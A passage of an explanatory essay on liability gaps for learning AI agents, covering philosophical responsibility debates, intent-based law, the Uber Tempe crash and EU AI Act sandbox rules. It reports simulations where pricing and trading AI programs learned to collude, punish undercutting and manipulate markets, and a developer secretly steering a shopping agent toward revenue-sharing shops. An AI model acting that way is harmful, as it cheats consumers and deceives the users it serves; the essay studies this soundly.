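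Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do. He also observes that society already uses insurance and taxes to cover some losses that are nobody's fault.

An obvious reply is that the maker knows roughly how often the machine will go wrong. Matthias dismisses this too quickly in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error. The lender in the earlier example could predict about 50 unlawful offers without knowing which customers would get them. A factory owner who knows that an unguarded saw will injure about two workers a year is to blame for the injuries, even if he can't predict which workers will be hurt.

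The argument is more convincing when an agent learns a strategy that nobody had thought of, as when Cursor's coding agent learned to ask needless questions.

### Blame for releasing the agent

The most direct answer to Matthias is that people can be to blame for an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he was sober when he decided to drink. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, apply this to machines. They argue that the people who design, build and regulate a machine, whom they call its "enablers", can be indirectly to blame for what it does. If no enabler did anything wrong, the harm was an accident and blame was never appropriate.

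On this account, Matthias's own premise undermines his conclusion that no one is clearly to blame. If the designer has to permit errors, then permitting them is a decision, and others can ask whether it was reasonable.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. A gap would exist only if blame were fitting but nobody could be blamed. But blame is fitting only if there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be no reason to do something impossible. This argument seems to change only how the problem is described. A defender of the gap could say instead that learning machines will cause more serious harm for which nobody is at fault, and the victims would notice no difference.

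Their positive proposal is more useful. They say an agent has a "control gap" when it has less control over its behaviour than it should and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk, and that its enablers have a duty to close the gap. A lending agent with no programmed cap on charges has an obvious control gap, which the lender can close with a short piece of code. If the lender does so and tests the agent properly, a remaining violation may be nobody's fault. Matthias and his critics then disagree about how many such cases there are. He would include most behaviour that a machine learns in use, while they would include only what is left after everyone has taken proper care.

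What counts as proper care is partly a technical question. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that a mathematical guarantee that a learner will rarely make mistakes does not rule out serious ones. A developer who relies on such a guarantee still has to ask how bad the worst mistakes could be. Marino and Tamburrini also think Matthias conflates moral blame with legal liability. Parents may have to pay for damage their children do, and firms for harm their products do, even when nobody can trace a clear causal chain back to them.

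### Owing an explanation

Other critics think that Matthias focuses too much on blame. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, is more specific and uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if he shrugged and drove on, and the child's parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

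Kiener holds that someone owes this kind of answer if they caused a harm and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything that duty required. Many people meet both conditions when an AI system causes harm. With a driverless lorry, they might include the programmers, the testers, the compliance staff, the designers of the warning display and the user. Kiener therefore thinks there is too much responsibility to handle easily, rather than too little.

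This may be right about what people owe each other, but an explanation doesn't compensate an overcharged borrower or give a regulator grounds for a fine. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes these needs by dividing the problem into four gaps. The table applies this division to the lending agent.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
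|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The agent learns an unlawful sales tactic that nobody could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those it affects | The credit officer cannot tell a borrower why the agent chose the price |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation to citizens | A council runs a loan scheme with a contractor's agent and cannot explain its decisions |
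| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and act on it | Engineers tune the agent for profit and assume that lawyers will check the rest |

The division shows why one remedy will not be enough. Compulsory insurance would pay the borrower but leave all four gaps open, and software that explained its prices would help mostly with the second and third. The division also shows that learning is only part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large bureaucracies were producing harm without a culprit long before they used AI, and worry that people who can reliably escape blame will take less care.

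### Offences that require intent

The same problem arises in law because many offences depend on a state of mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out the four levels in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. If the lender's managers wanted the agent to make unlawful offers, they acted with purpose. If they switched on exploration knowing that a quarter of the offer types broke the cap, they acted with knowledge, because they knew that unlawful offers were practically certain. If they suspected a problem and ignored it, they were probably reckless. If it never occurred to them to check, they were at most negligent, which is not enough for many serious crimes.

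A learned strategy is harder to fit into this scheme, because at release there may have been nothing for the managers to know. In October 2026 Gabriel Weil warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the warning, along with experts' doubts about the main US hacking law, which requires proof of intent. The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, so a gap in existing liability law would matter more than usual.

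Members of Congress have proposed two ways to assign liability when no one is clearly to blame. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Only Trahan's draft would cover violations that careful developers could not have foreseen.

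Gervais and Nay think the difficulty is smaller than it looks, because courts have never been able to observe intent directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to the sale of his farm although he said he had signed as a joke, since his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' intentions to them. American statutes recognise contracts that software makes without human review. Gervais and Nay would similarly attribute an agent's conduct to the people or firms it acts for, without treating the agent as a legal person.

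This works well for contracts, where the question is whether a firm is bound by what its agent agreed to. It works less well for crimes. When a court convicts a company because an employee committed fraud, at least one person meant to deceive, but there may be no such person when an AI agent learned the strategy.

### Algorithms that learned to collude

Pricing software provides the best-known evidence that this can happen. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sold competing products. A simple reinforcement learning program set each firm's price, choosing from 15 options in each round. It received the previous round's prices as input and its firm's profit as a reward. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. At first they chose mostly at random,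 but they did so less often as the simulation went on.

The researchers compared the average profit, π, with the profit under ordinary competition, π<sub>N</sub>, and the profit the two firms would have made as a single monopoly, π<sub>M</sub>.

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. At those levels, a firm that would earn £100 under competition and £150 under monopoly would earn between £135 and £145.

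High prices alone might only show that the programs had failed to learn to compete. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both then returned to the high price over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels enforce their agreements. Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The measure fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

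The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, more than any shop could run with real customers, though a firm could train them in simulation first. Later systems learn much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed language models to set prices for long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues found that, where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

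Financial trading raises the same problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, placed reinforcement learning traders in a simulated market where each had private information about an asset's value. The traders earned more than competition would have allowed, with no agreement or communication. In some conditions they did this by learning to punish aggressive trading, as the pricing programs had. In others, they all gave up aggressive trading because they wrongly learned from unlucky losses that it was unprofitable. They ended up behaving like a cartel, but it would be very strange to describe this as a conspiracy.

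In an earlier simulation by Takanobu Mizuta, published in 2020, a program searched for profitable trading strategies in an artificial market where its own orders moved the price. It found that manipulating the market was the most profitable strategy, although its builder had not intended this.

All of these results except those from the petrol stations come from simplified simulations. They show that such behaviour can arise from an ordinary instruction to make money, but not how often it occurs in practice. They also make it harder to call the behaviour unforeseeable, because a firm that gives a learning program control of its prices in 2026 has had at least six years' notice that the program may learn to collude.

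The legal consequences depend on how lawmakers wrote the rule. Competition law in the United States and the EU prohibits firms from agreeing or coordinating on prices, but a firm does not break the law just by charging a high price and reacting to its rivals. If two programs independently arrive at high prices, there may be no violation for anyone to answer for. If that is so, the gap is in the prohibition, and better rules about blame would not close it.

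In cases of market manipulation, the wording of the law can make a large difference. The American ban on spoofing (placing orders to mislead other traders) applies to someone who intends to cancel the order before it is carried out. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers trades and orders that are likely to give misleading signals, so a regulator can focus mainly on the orders' effect on the market. The same learned strategy could therefore be easier to penalise in the EU than in the United States.

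### Standards that do not depend on intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would extend the second approach. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already holds humans to a stricter standard, such as strict liability, they would apply the same standard to AI. They aim to prevent anyone from lowering their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

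The proposals rest on an account of why the law considers states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must prove that the defendant had some understanding that the messages were threatening, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of saying something illegal by accident. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so this reason for requiring intent does not apply to it.

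That argument is persuasive for damages and for fines on companies. It is less persuasive for criminal charges against individuals, because the person imprisoned would be an engineer, who does have freedom to protect. If a human trader must act deliberately to commit an offence, it seems unfair to convict a programmer of the same offence for carelessness. Legislators could avoid this unfairness by creating a separate, lesser offence of releasing an agent without reasonable precautions.

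O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agents themselves. Their proposed "Law-Following AIs", summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, would refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the people they work for. The duties would not necessarily make the agents legal persons. Since current models can read and reason about legal texts, developers would not have to translate every rule into code. This could help with rules that a simple mask cannot enforce, such as a requirement to treat customers fairly.

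An agent has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, so a duty placed on it does not by itself establish whom a victim can sue. But the duty would let courts rule the agent's act unlawful without looking for a human who intended it, and it would give developers a standard to build to. With online learning, an agent that obeys the law at release could later break it if its owner keeps retraining it on profit alone, so somebody would have to test it again after each update.

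Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that the law needs anything so new. Herbosch thinks that many scholars exaggerate how much AI differs from other products, and that its special difficulties arise mostly in very complex systems and in systems whose benefits go largely to third parties. Courts have faced similar problems before. In medical malpractice cases, for example, they have found ways to decide even though it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient.

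One of Herbosch's proposals is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American product law distinguishes manufacturing defects, where something went wrong in making a particular item, from design defects, where the whole product line is unsafe. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while a claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If courts agreed with Herbosch, a developer that left failed actions out of the training data, as Cursor did when its agent learned to issue invalid commands, would be in much the same position as a manufacturer that sold a faulty item.

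Courts could adopt much of this approach without waiting for legislators. But tort law deals with compensation, so even a perfectly repaired version would not determine whether anyone had committed a crime, which is a large part of what Weil was warning about.

### When several firms shaped the agent

Often several people are partly to blame for an AI agent's violation, and each can blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The European think tank interface lists it among the main obstacles to holding anyone liable for an AI agent, along with the difficulty of proving that a harm was preventable.

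Ayres and Balkin would give each firm a duty that fits its role. They compare the companies that train a language model, fine-tune it and offer it to the public to the firms that together make a finished consumer product. Each would have to take reasonable care with the part it controls, including its choice of training material. The Regulatory Review also describes Christina Lee's argument that developers act as "shadow principals". A developer can set up a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer, and a user who thinks the agent works only for them will never see that instruction. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill, would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions, which would at least make it easier to find out what happened.

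The EU AI Act tries to settle part of the question in advance by deciding who counts as the provider, the party with the heaviest duties. Under Article 25, a fine-tuner, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
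- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

The third situation is the most likely one for the lending agent. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a firm that adapts a general-purpose assistant to decide who gets a loan becomes the provider. An agent that only sets the price after a human has approved the loan is a harder case. Learning in use does not count as a substantial modification if the original provider planned for the changes and documented them when it first assessed the system. A lender whose agent learns within that plan remains a deployer, but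 a lender that retrains it in some other way may become the provider without noticing.

A separate test applies to the underlying general-purpose model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Few fine-tuners will come close. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of text. A model with 10 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would have taken

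$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{23}$$

calculations, so the threshold would be 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of loan records takes about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is some 33,000 times too little. Even if the lender repeated this every five hours for a year, the total would be only about 5% of the threshold.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much a firm has changed a model's behaviour, because a small amount of fine-tuning can teach an agent to overcharge. The fine-tuner in this example would have no duties as a provider of the model, but it could still be the provider of the whole lending system, because Article 25 applies according to what the system is for.

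### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Philosophers' standard example of a responsibility gap is an accident with a self-driving car, and *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* mentions her death alongside it. The details of her case show how blame can be divided when a company is still testing a system.

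According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it lost track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while the car was driving itself. Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one.

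That one employee was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up too late. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, and none of the engineers or managers faced charges. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

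It is hard to call this a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the car was not learning as it drove and the fatal weaknesses came from identifiable decisions about braking, staffing and what the software should expect on the road. Many people could have acted differently, but only the one in the driver's seat faced criminal charges.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the blame falls on the operator as the nearest human, who may have had little control, and the technology and its makers are protected. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected,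 suddenly leaving confused pilots in control.

Vasquez is an imperfect example because she was neglecting her only task. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and a company that relies on them to do so for hours can expect some to stop paying attention. The credit officer who is supposed to supervise 10,000 automated loan offers is in a similar position. If the agent overcharges someone, the officer's name will be on the file, while the person who set the exploration rate may work for another company.

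Legislators can prevent learned behaviour from leaving no one clearly to blame. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which interface discusses as a precedent for AI agents, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car is immune from most offences that arise from the way it drives itself, and the company behind the car answers to the regulator. The immunity covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as safe to drive themselves, so it would not have protected a safety driver in a test car like Uber's.

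## The view that supervised testing should be spared fines but not damages: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a firm that tests an AI system in a regulatory sandbox and follows the plan it agreed with the regulator is exempt from administrative fines for breaking the Act. Anyone the test harms can still claim compensation. Britain's immunity for people in self-driving cars, by contrast, does not cover test vehicles.

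### The bargain

Supporters think everyone gains from this arrangement. The regulator sees how a new system behaves before the public depends on it. The firm can ask what the law requires, and report what went wrong, without giving the regulator grounds for a fine. Victims keep the claims they would have had anyway. *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law from Europalov, includes the recitals to the European Commission's rules for these schemes. The recitals describe "a collaborative approach" that also improves authorities' understanding of emerging risks.

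There is a moral reason to treat fines and damages differently. A firm that did what its regulator approved has done little to deserve punishment, but the people it harmed still have a loss that somebody must bear.

The lending example shows how both sides could benefit. Move the lender to an EU country with a similar cap on charges, and read the pounds as euros. As before, 20 customers overpay by €240 in total, and only two get their money back. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a €50,000 fine. The lender then expects to pay compensation of *p* × *h*, as in the earlier formula, plus the chance of a fine, *q*, times its size, *F*:

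$$p \times h + q \times F = 0.1 \times 240 + 0.01 \times 50{,}000 = 524$$

In a sandbox, the regulator could insist that the lender refund every overcharged customer. The lender would then pay €240 and no fine, saving €284 before the costs of taking part, and the customers would get back €216 more than they otherwise would. But the Act does not oblige the regulator to ask for a refund. Without one, the lender would expect to pay only €24 and the customers would gain nothing.

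Leaving damages in place also makes a firm less frank with the regulator, because an incident it reports may become evidence in a customer's lawsuit. Protecting the firm from both fines and damages would encourage it to be more open, but victims would have to bear their own losses.

### The wording of Article 57(12)

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, an unofficial copy of the Act, reproduces the rule's three sentences with the 2026 amendments. Under the first, providers and prospective providers in a sandbox "remain liable under applicable Union and national liability law" for damage the experiment does to third parties. This preserves existing claims but creates no new ones. A borrower who would have to prove carelessness outside the sandbox must also prove it inside. Someone injured in a trial may have a weaker claim than a later customer, because the Product Liability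 Directive excuses a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service.

The second sentence bars fines for infringements of the AI Act if "prospective providers" observe the plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. "Good faith" applies only to the guidance, so a firm that honestly misunderstands some advice should keep its protection, but a firm that departs from the plan may lose it.

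This makes the plan matter a great deal for an agent that explores. If the firm promises that every offer will stay under the cap, the first unlawful offer breaches the plan. A plan that is vague about what the agent may try is safer for the firm, but the regulator has then approved something it doesn't understand. A sensible plan would state the exploration rate, list the actions the software blocks, and set the number of violations at which the firm must stop the test.

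The sentence on liability covers both existing and prospective providers, but the sentence on fines covers only prospective ones. On a strict reading, a firm whose system is already on the market could enter a sandbox, remain liable for damage and get no relief from fines. On a more generous reading, a firm testing a new version is the prospective provider of that version.

Neither sentence mentions deployers, but *Article 58*, a page from the European Commission's guide to the Act, says providers may apply for a sandbox in partnership with them. A lender that joins a trial of another firm's agent could therefore lack the protection from AI Act fines that its supplier has. The lender could avoid this by applying as the prospective provider, but it would then take on that role's heavier duties.

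The third sentence bars fines under other laws, such as data protection or consumer credit law, if the authority responsible for the relevant law was "actively involved" in supervising the system and gave guidance on how to comply. An authority that only knew about the trial can still impose a fine. The sentence does not repeat the requirement to follow the guidance, though a court would probably infer it. It also does not limit the protection to prospective providers, so a deployer has a better argument for relief from these fines than from fines under the AI Act.

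This relief covers only administrative fines. A regulator can still issue a warning or order changes, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also impose daily penalty payments on firms it supervises to make them obey its orders. The Act treats these payments separately from fines.

### Stopping a test and leaving the sandbox

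In return for giving up fines, the authority can intervene early. Under Article 57(11), participants must adequately reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges during development or testing. If they cannot, the authority may suspend the test or their participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office.

This power will work on an agent that learns quickly only if the authority receives information quickly. The lending agent could make all 10,000 offers before an official opened the first monthly report. The listed risks also cover some harms more clearly than others. An agent that offers worse terms to one ethnic group clearly threatens a fundamental right, but it is harder to say that about a €12 overcharge. The authority would do better to write the cap into the plan.

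The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, would have let authorities order a suspension for a breach of the plan. Firms could also have requested a suspension, which might suit one that was losing control of its agent.

When a trial ends, the authority gives the firm an exit report on what the firm did and learned. If the firm asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the firm completed. Under Article 57(7), the firm may use these documents to help show that its system complies with the Act. Inspectors and certification bodies must count them in the firm's favour and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent.

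According to the recitals that Europalov reproduces, a system that leaves a sandbox is not presumed to comply, so the exit report does not count as approval. This caution makes sense for any product, and especially for an agent that keeps learning, because the report describes a version that may be replaced within hours.

Victims may never see the report. The draft would have required the report to record any serious incidents, but under Article 57(8) the full report can be published only if both the firm and the authority explicitly agree. A firm facing claims has a reason to refuse. The draft would have allowed the authority to publish key findings that were not confidential, but these would help other firms more than they would help a borrower trying to prove what happened to a particular loan.

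### The line at market release

Under Article 57(5), a sandbox covers a system only for a limited time before the provider markets it or puts it into service. This leaves out most online learning, which usually happens after release. Cursor, for example, could test an early version of its coding agent in a sandbox, but it couldn't keep the agent there while selling it.

The draft rules contained a partial exception for a system already on the market if its provider was going to modify it substantially. Changes that the provider planned for do not count as substantial. Oddly, this means a careful firm that had planned how its agent would learn could not use the exception, but a firm that wanted to retrain its agent in a way it had not foreseen could. This makes some sense because unplanned changes need more supervision, but it leaves the sandbox mainly for testing new versions and hardly ever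 for supervising continuous learning.

The cut-off makes sense because without it, firms could keep a product in a sandbox while selling it widely, turning a temporary test into a permanent exemption from fines. But it also means that the authority's sandbox supervision ends just as the agent begins to interact with the most people.

### Testing without a sandbox

A firm does not need a sandbox to develop an agent. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act until the firm markets the system or puts it into service, though other laws still apply. Training in simulation and tests inside an office usually fall within this exclusion. It does not cover real-world testing, the temporary trial of a system on real people or in real settings before release. (The AI Office's powers over unreleased general-purpose models are a separate question.)

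Article 60 lets providers run real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, alone or with deployers. A provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and get its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

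The main protections for the people involved are:

- **Consent.** They must agree after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and what their rights are. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- **Reversibility.** The firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- **Supervision.** Qualified people must oversee the test, and authorities can inspect it without warning.
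- **Liability.** The provider is liable under ordinary law for any damage the test causes.

Consent would remove much of the unfairness of the lending agent's exploration, because borrowers would know they were part of an experiment. It would also make the experiment less informative, since people who agree to such a trial may shop for loans more carefully than people who do not. An overcharge is simple to reverse, because the lender can recalculate the price and refund the difference. Reversing a refusal is harder, because a borrower who needed the money for Friday's rent gains little from an approval the following week.

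Article 60 offers no relief from fines. Its main benefit is that a test meeting all the conditions does not count as marketing the system or putting it into service, so the duties that begin at release do not yet apply. A firm that skips a condition, such as obtaining consent, risks having released a high-risk system without the necessary checks.

It is less clear whether the same protections apply to a real-world test inside a sandbox, because Article 60 covers tests outside one. Article 58 leaves the authority and the firm to agree on "appropriate safeguards", and Article 57(5) requires them to include any real-world testing plan in the sandbox plan. An authority could avoid the uncertainty by requiring consent and reversibility in every such test.

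Article 60a, which the EU added in 2026, applies to AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. A country that chooses to allow real-world tests of these products must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. The framework must include most of the protections in Article 60, including consent and liability, and the firm must agree a plan with the authority in advance. But the framework does not have to require reversibility. This omission was probably unavoidable, since nobody can undo a car's late braking. The Act's safeguards are therefore weakest in the tests most likely to injure someone, so the victim's claim for damages matters more there.

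### What the relief is worth so far

The European Parliament and Council made the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which they signed in July. The regulation gave each country until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have a sandbox running. Countries can share one to meet this duty. The regulation also extended real-world testing under Article 60, which had covered uses such as lending and hiring, to products such as medical devices. The wider testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

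The AI Office may now run its own sandbox. It would be open to systems that the Office supervises, chiefly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform. A model company could test its own agent there, but the lender in the example could not, because a different firm built the model it uses. Small firms get priority, though few build both a general-purpose model and a product on top of it.

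The regulation's most important change for the bargain was to postpone the duties on high-risk systems. Those for uses such as creditworthiness checks now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a lender could spend four months in it before the high-risk duties apply, and relief from fines for breaking them would have no effect during that time.

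Some parts of the Act already apply, including its bans on certain practices and its requirement that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Relief from fines under these rules has some value, although no sensible authority would approve a plan that involved a banned practice.

Even after December 2027, the relief may be worth less than it appears. It protects firms that follow the plan, but those firms have not yet released their systems, so most of their duties as providers have not begun. The relief then mainly protects them against the consequences of an honest mistake, such as running a pilot that a regulator later decides was a commercial launch.

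The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large firms and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000. Under EU data protection law, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, for firms of every size. Regulators rarely fine small firms anything close to €20 million, but a start-up still has more reason to want the data protection authority in its sandbox than to want relief from fines under the AI Act.

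Advice may be the greater attraction. Firms can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following official technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, found that only one had been published, on quality management. Until the others are published, an authority's guidance is one of the few ways a firm can find out how much human oversight or accuracy is enough.

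### The Commission's detailed rules

The Commission adopted its rules for running sandboxes as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026, and published them the next day. The rules are meant to keep the 27 member countries from each creating a different scheme. According to the recitals, authorities should use common selection criteria and templates. Small firms should normally take part free of charge, while other firms may have to pay the actual cost. Firms can appeal if an authority rejects them.

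The Commission's draft, published in December 2025, would require the plan to state which legal duties the trial covered, when it would end and the safeguards for managing risk. The plan would need a procedure for reporting serious incidents only where this was "necessary and appropriate given the risks". The draft also made participants responsible for complying with any EU law that nobody was supervising in the sandbox. A firm that brought in a lending agent to discuss human oversight could therefore not claim later that the trial had also covered the agent's prices.

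The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, responded in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026). Its most important point for a learning agent concerned the reuse of personal data. Article 59 of the AI Act allows some reuse in sandboxes, but only to develop systems in the public interest. Firms developing other systems still need a separate legal basis under data protection law, and the Supervisor asked the Commission to state this expressly. The recitals to the final regulation do not do so. Admission to a sandbox does not by itself allow a commercial lender's agent to learn from borrowers' records, though the lender might reasonably assume that it does.

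The Supervisor also wanted authorities to consult one another about fundamental rights, since a suspension may depend on a risk that another body understands better. The final recitals partly meet this request by providing that bodies responsible for fundamental rights should take part when a project raises issues within their remit. The Supervisor also doubted that officials could judge a proposal's economic viability, which was one of the draft's selection criteria. The final recitals discuss a proposal's maturity but not its viability.

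The Act refers to suspending a test temporarily or permanently, while the draft also used the word "termination". The Supervisor therefore also asked the Commission to make clear that authorities must notify the AI Office in either case. If authorities reported only permanent closures, the Office would never hear about an agent that several countries had each paused and restarted.

### Spain's sandbox and the missing ones

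*The Empty Sandbox* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's researchers that found only Spain had a sandbox in operation in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. The numbers will have changed since then, and the new deadline has made the work much less urgent.

Other countries have had some practice. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes pilots by EUSAiR, a European project that helps countries prepare. The pilots were to run from October 2025 to June 2026 and cover up to 90 uses of AI.

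Spain created its scheme by decree in November 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and admitted 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published 16 guides based on the work, covering topics such as risk management, human oversight and incident reporting. Firms that did not take part can use them too.

The Spanish firms joined when nobody could yet fine them under the Act's high-risk rules, so relief from such fines cannot have attracted them. Presumably they wanted advice, early experience or a good relationship with the regulator. This suggests sandboxes can attract firms without offering much legal protection, at least while the rules are new. But Spain's 12 systems are too few to show how often supervised tests harm people, or whether those people are compensated. Even if all 27 EU countries supervised as many systems as Spain, the total would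 be only 324.

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) groups the problems under capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. These problems make one another worse. An authority with too few experts gives slow or timid advice, so firms have less reason to apply, and the authority then gains little experience.

Uneven capacity could also influence which sandbox firms choose. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that providers might deliberately choose the less stringent schemes. Article 58 adds to this incentive by requiring that participation have the same legal effects across the EU, so a firm could in principle get a favourable exit report from the most lenient authority and use it everywhere else. The common criteria and templates should help, but they cannot make an understaffed authority as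 thorough as a well-staffed one.

### The lending agent in a sandbox

Suppose the lender tests its agent in a national sandbox after the high-risk duties have begun to apply. Assume that the agent counts as high-risk because it helps decide who gets a loan, and that the lender is its prospective provider. The agent again makes 50 unlawful offers, and 20 customers accept.

| Consequence | Outcome |
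|---|---|
| Fine under the AI Act | None, if the lender observed the plan and followed the guidance in good faith |
| Fine under consumer-credit law | Possible, unless the credit regulator helped supervise the agent and gave guidance |
| Borrowers' claims for the €240 | Unaffected |
| Order to suspend the test | Possible, if the agent poses a significant risk that the lender cannot reduce |
| Criminal charges or loss of licence | Unaffected |

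Of the possible fines, the lender should worry about the one under consumer-credit law. That law sets the cap on charges, so relief from AI Act fines doesn't cover a breach of the cap. If the sandbox's authority never invited the credit regulator, the lender could follow the plan perfectly and still be fined for all 20 agreements.

If the credit regulator did take part, it would surely first advise the lender to program the cap into the software. Following that advice would prevent all 50 offers, and a lender that ignored it would have a weak claim to protection. The relief from fines is therefore most useful where the regulator cannot give such precise advice. For example, a fine would be hard to justify if the agent tried a new way of presenting repayment options and an official who had approved the design later decided that it was unfair.

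The result changes if a fine-tuner is the prospective provider and the lender is only the deployer. The fine-tuner would then be the one protected from AI Act fines, but the lender would still have made the unlawful loans. Their contract should specify who pays for refunds.

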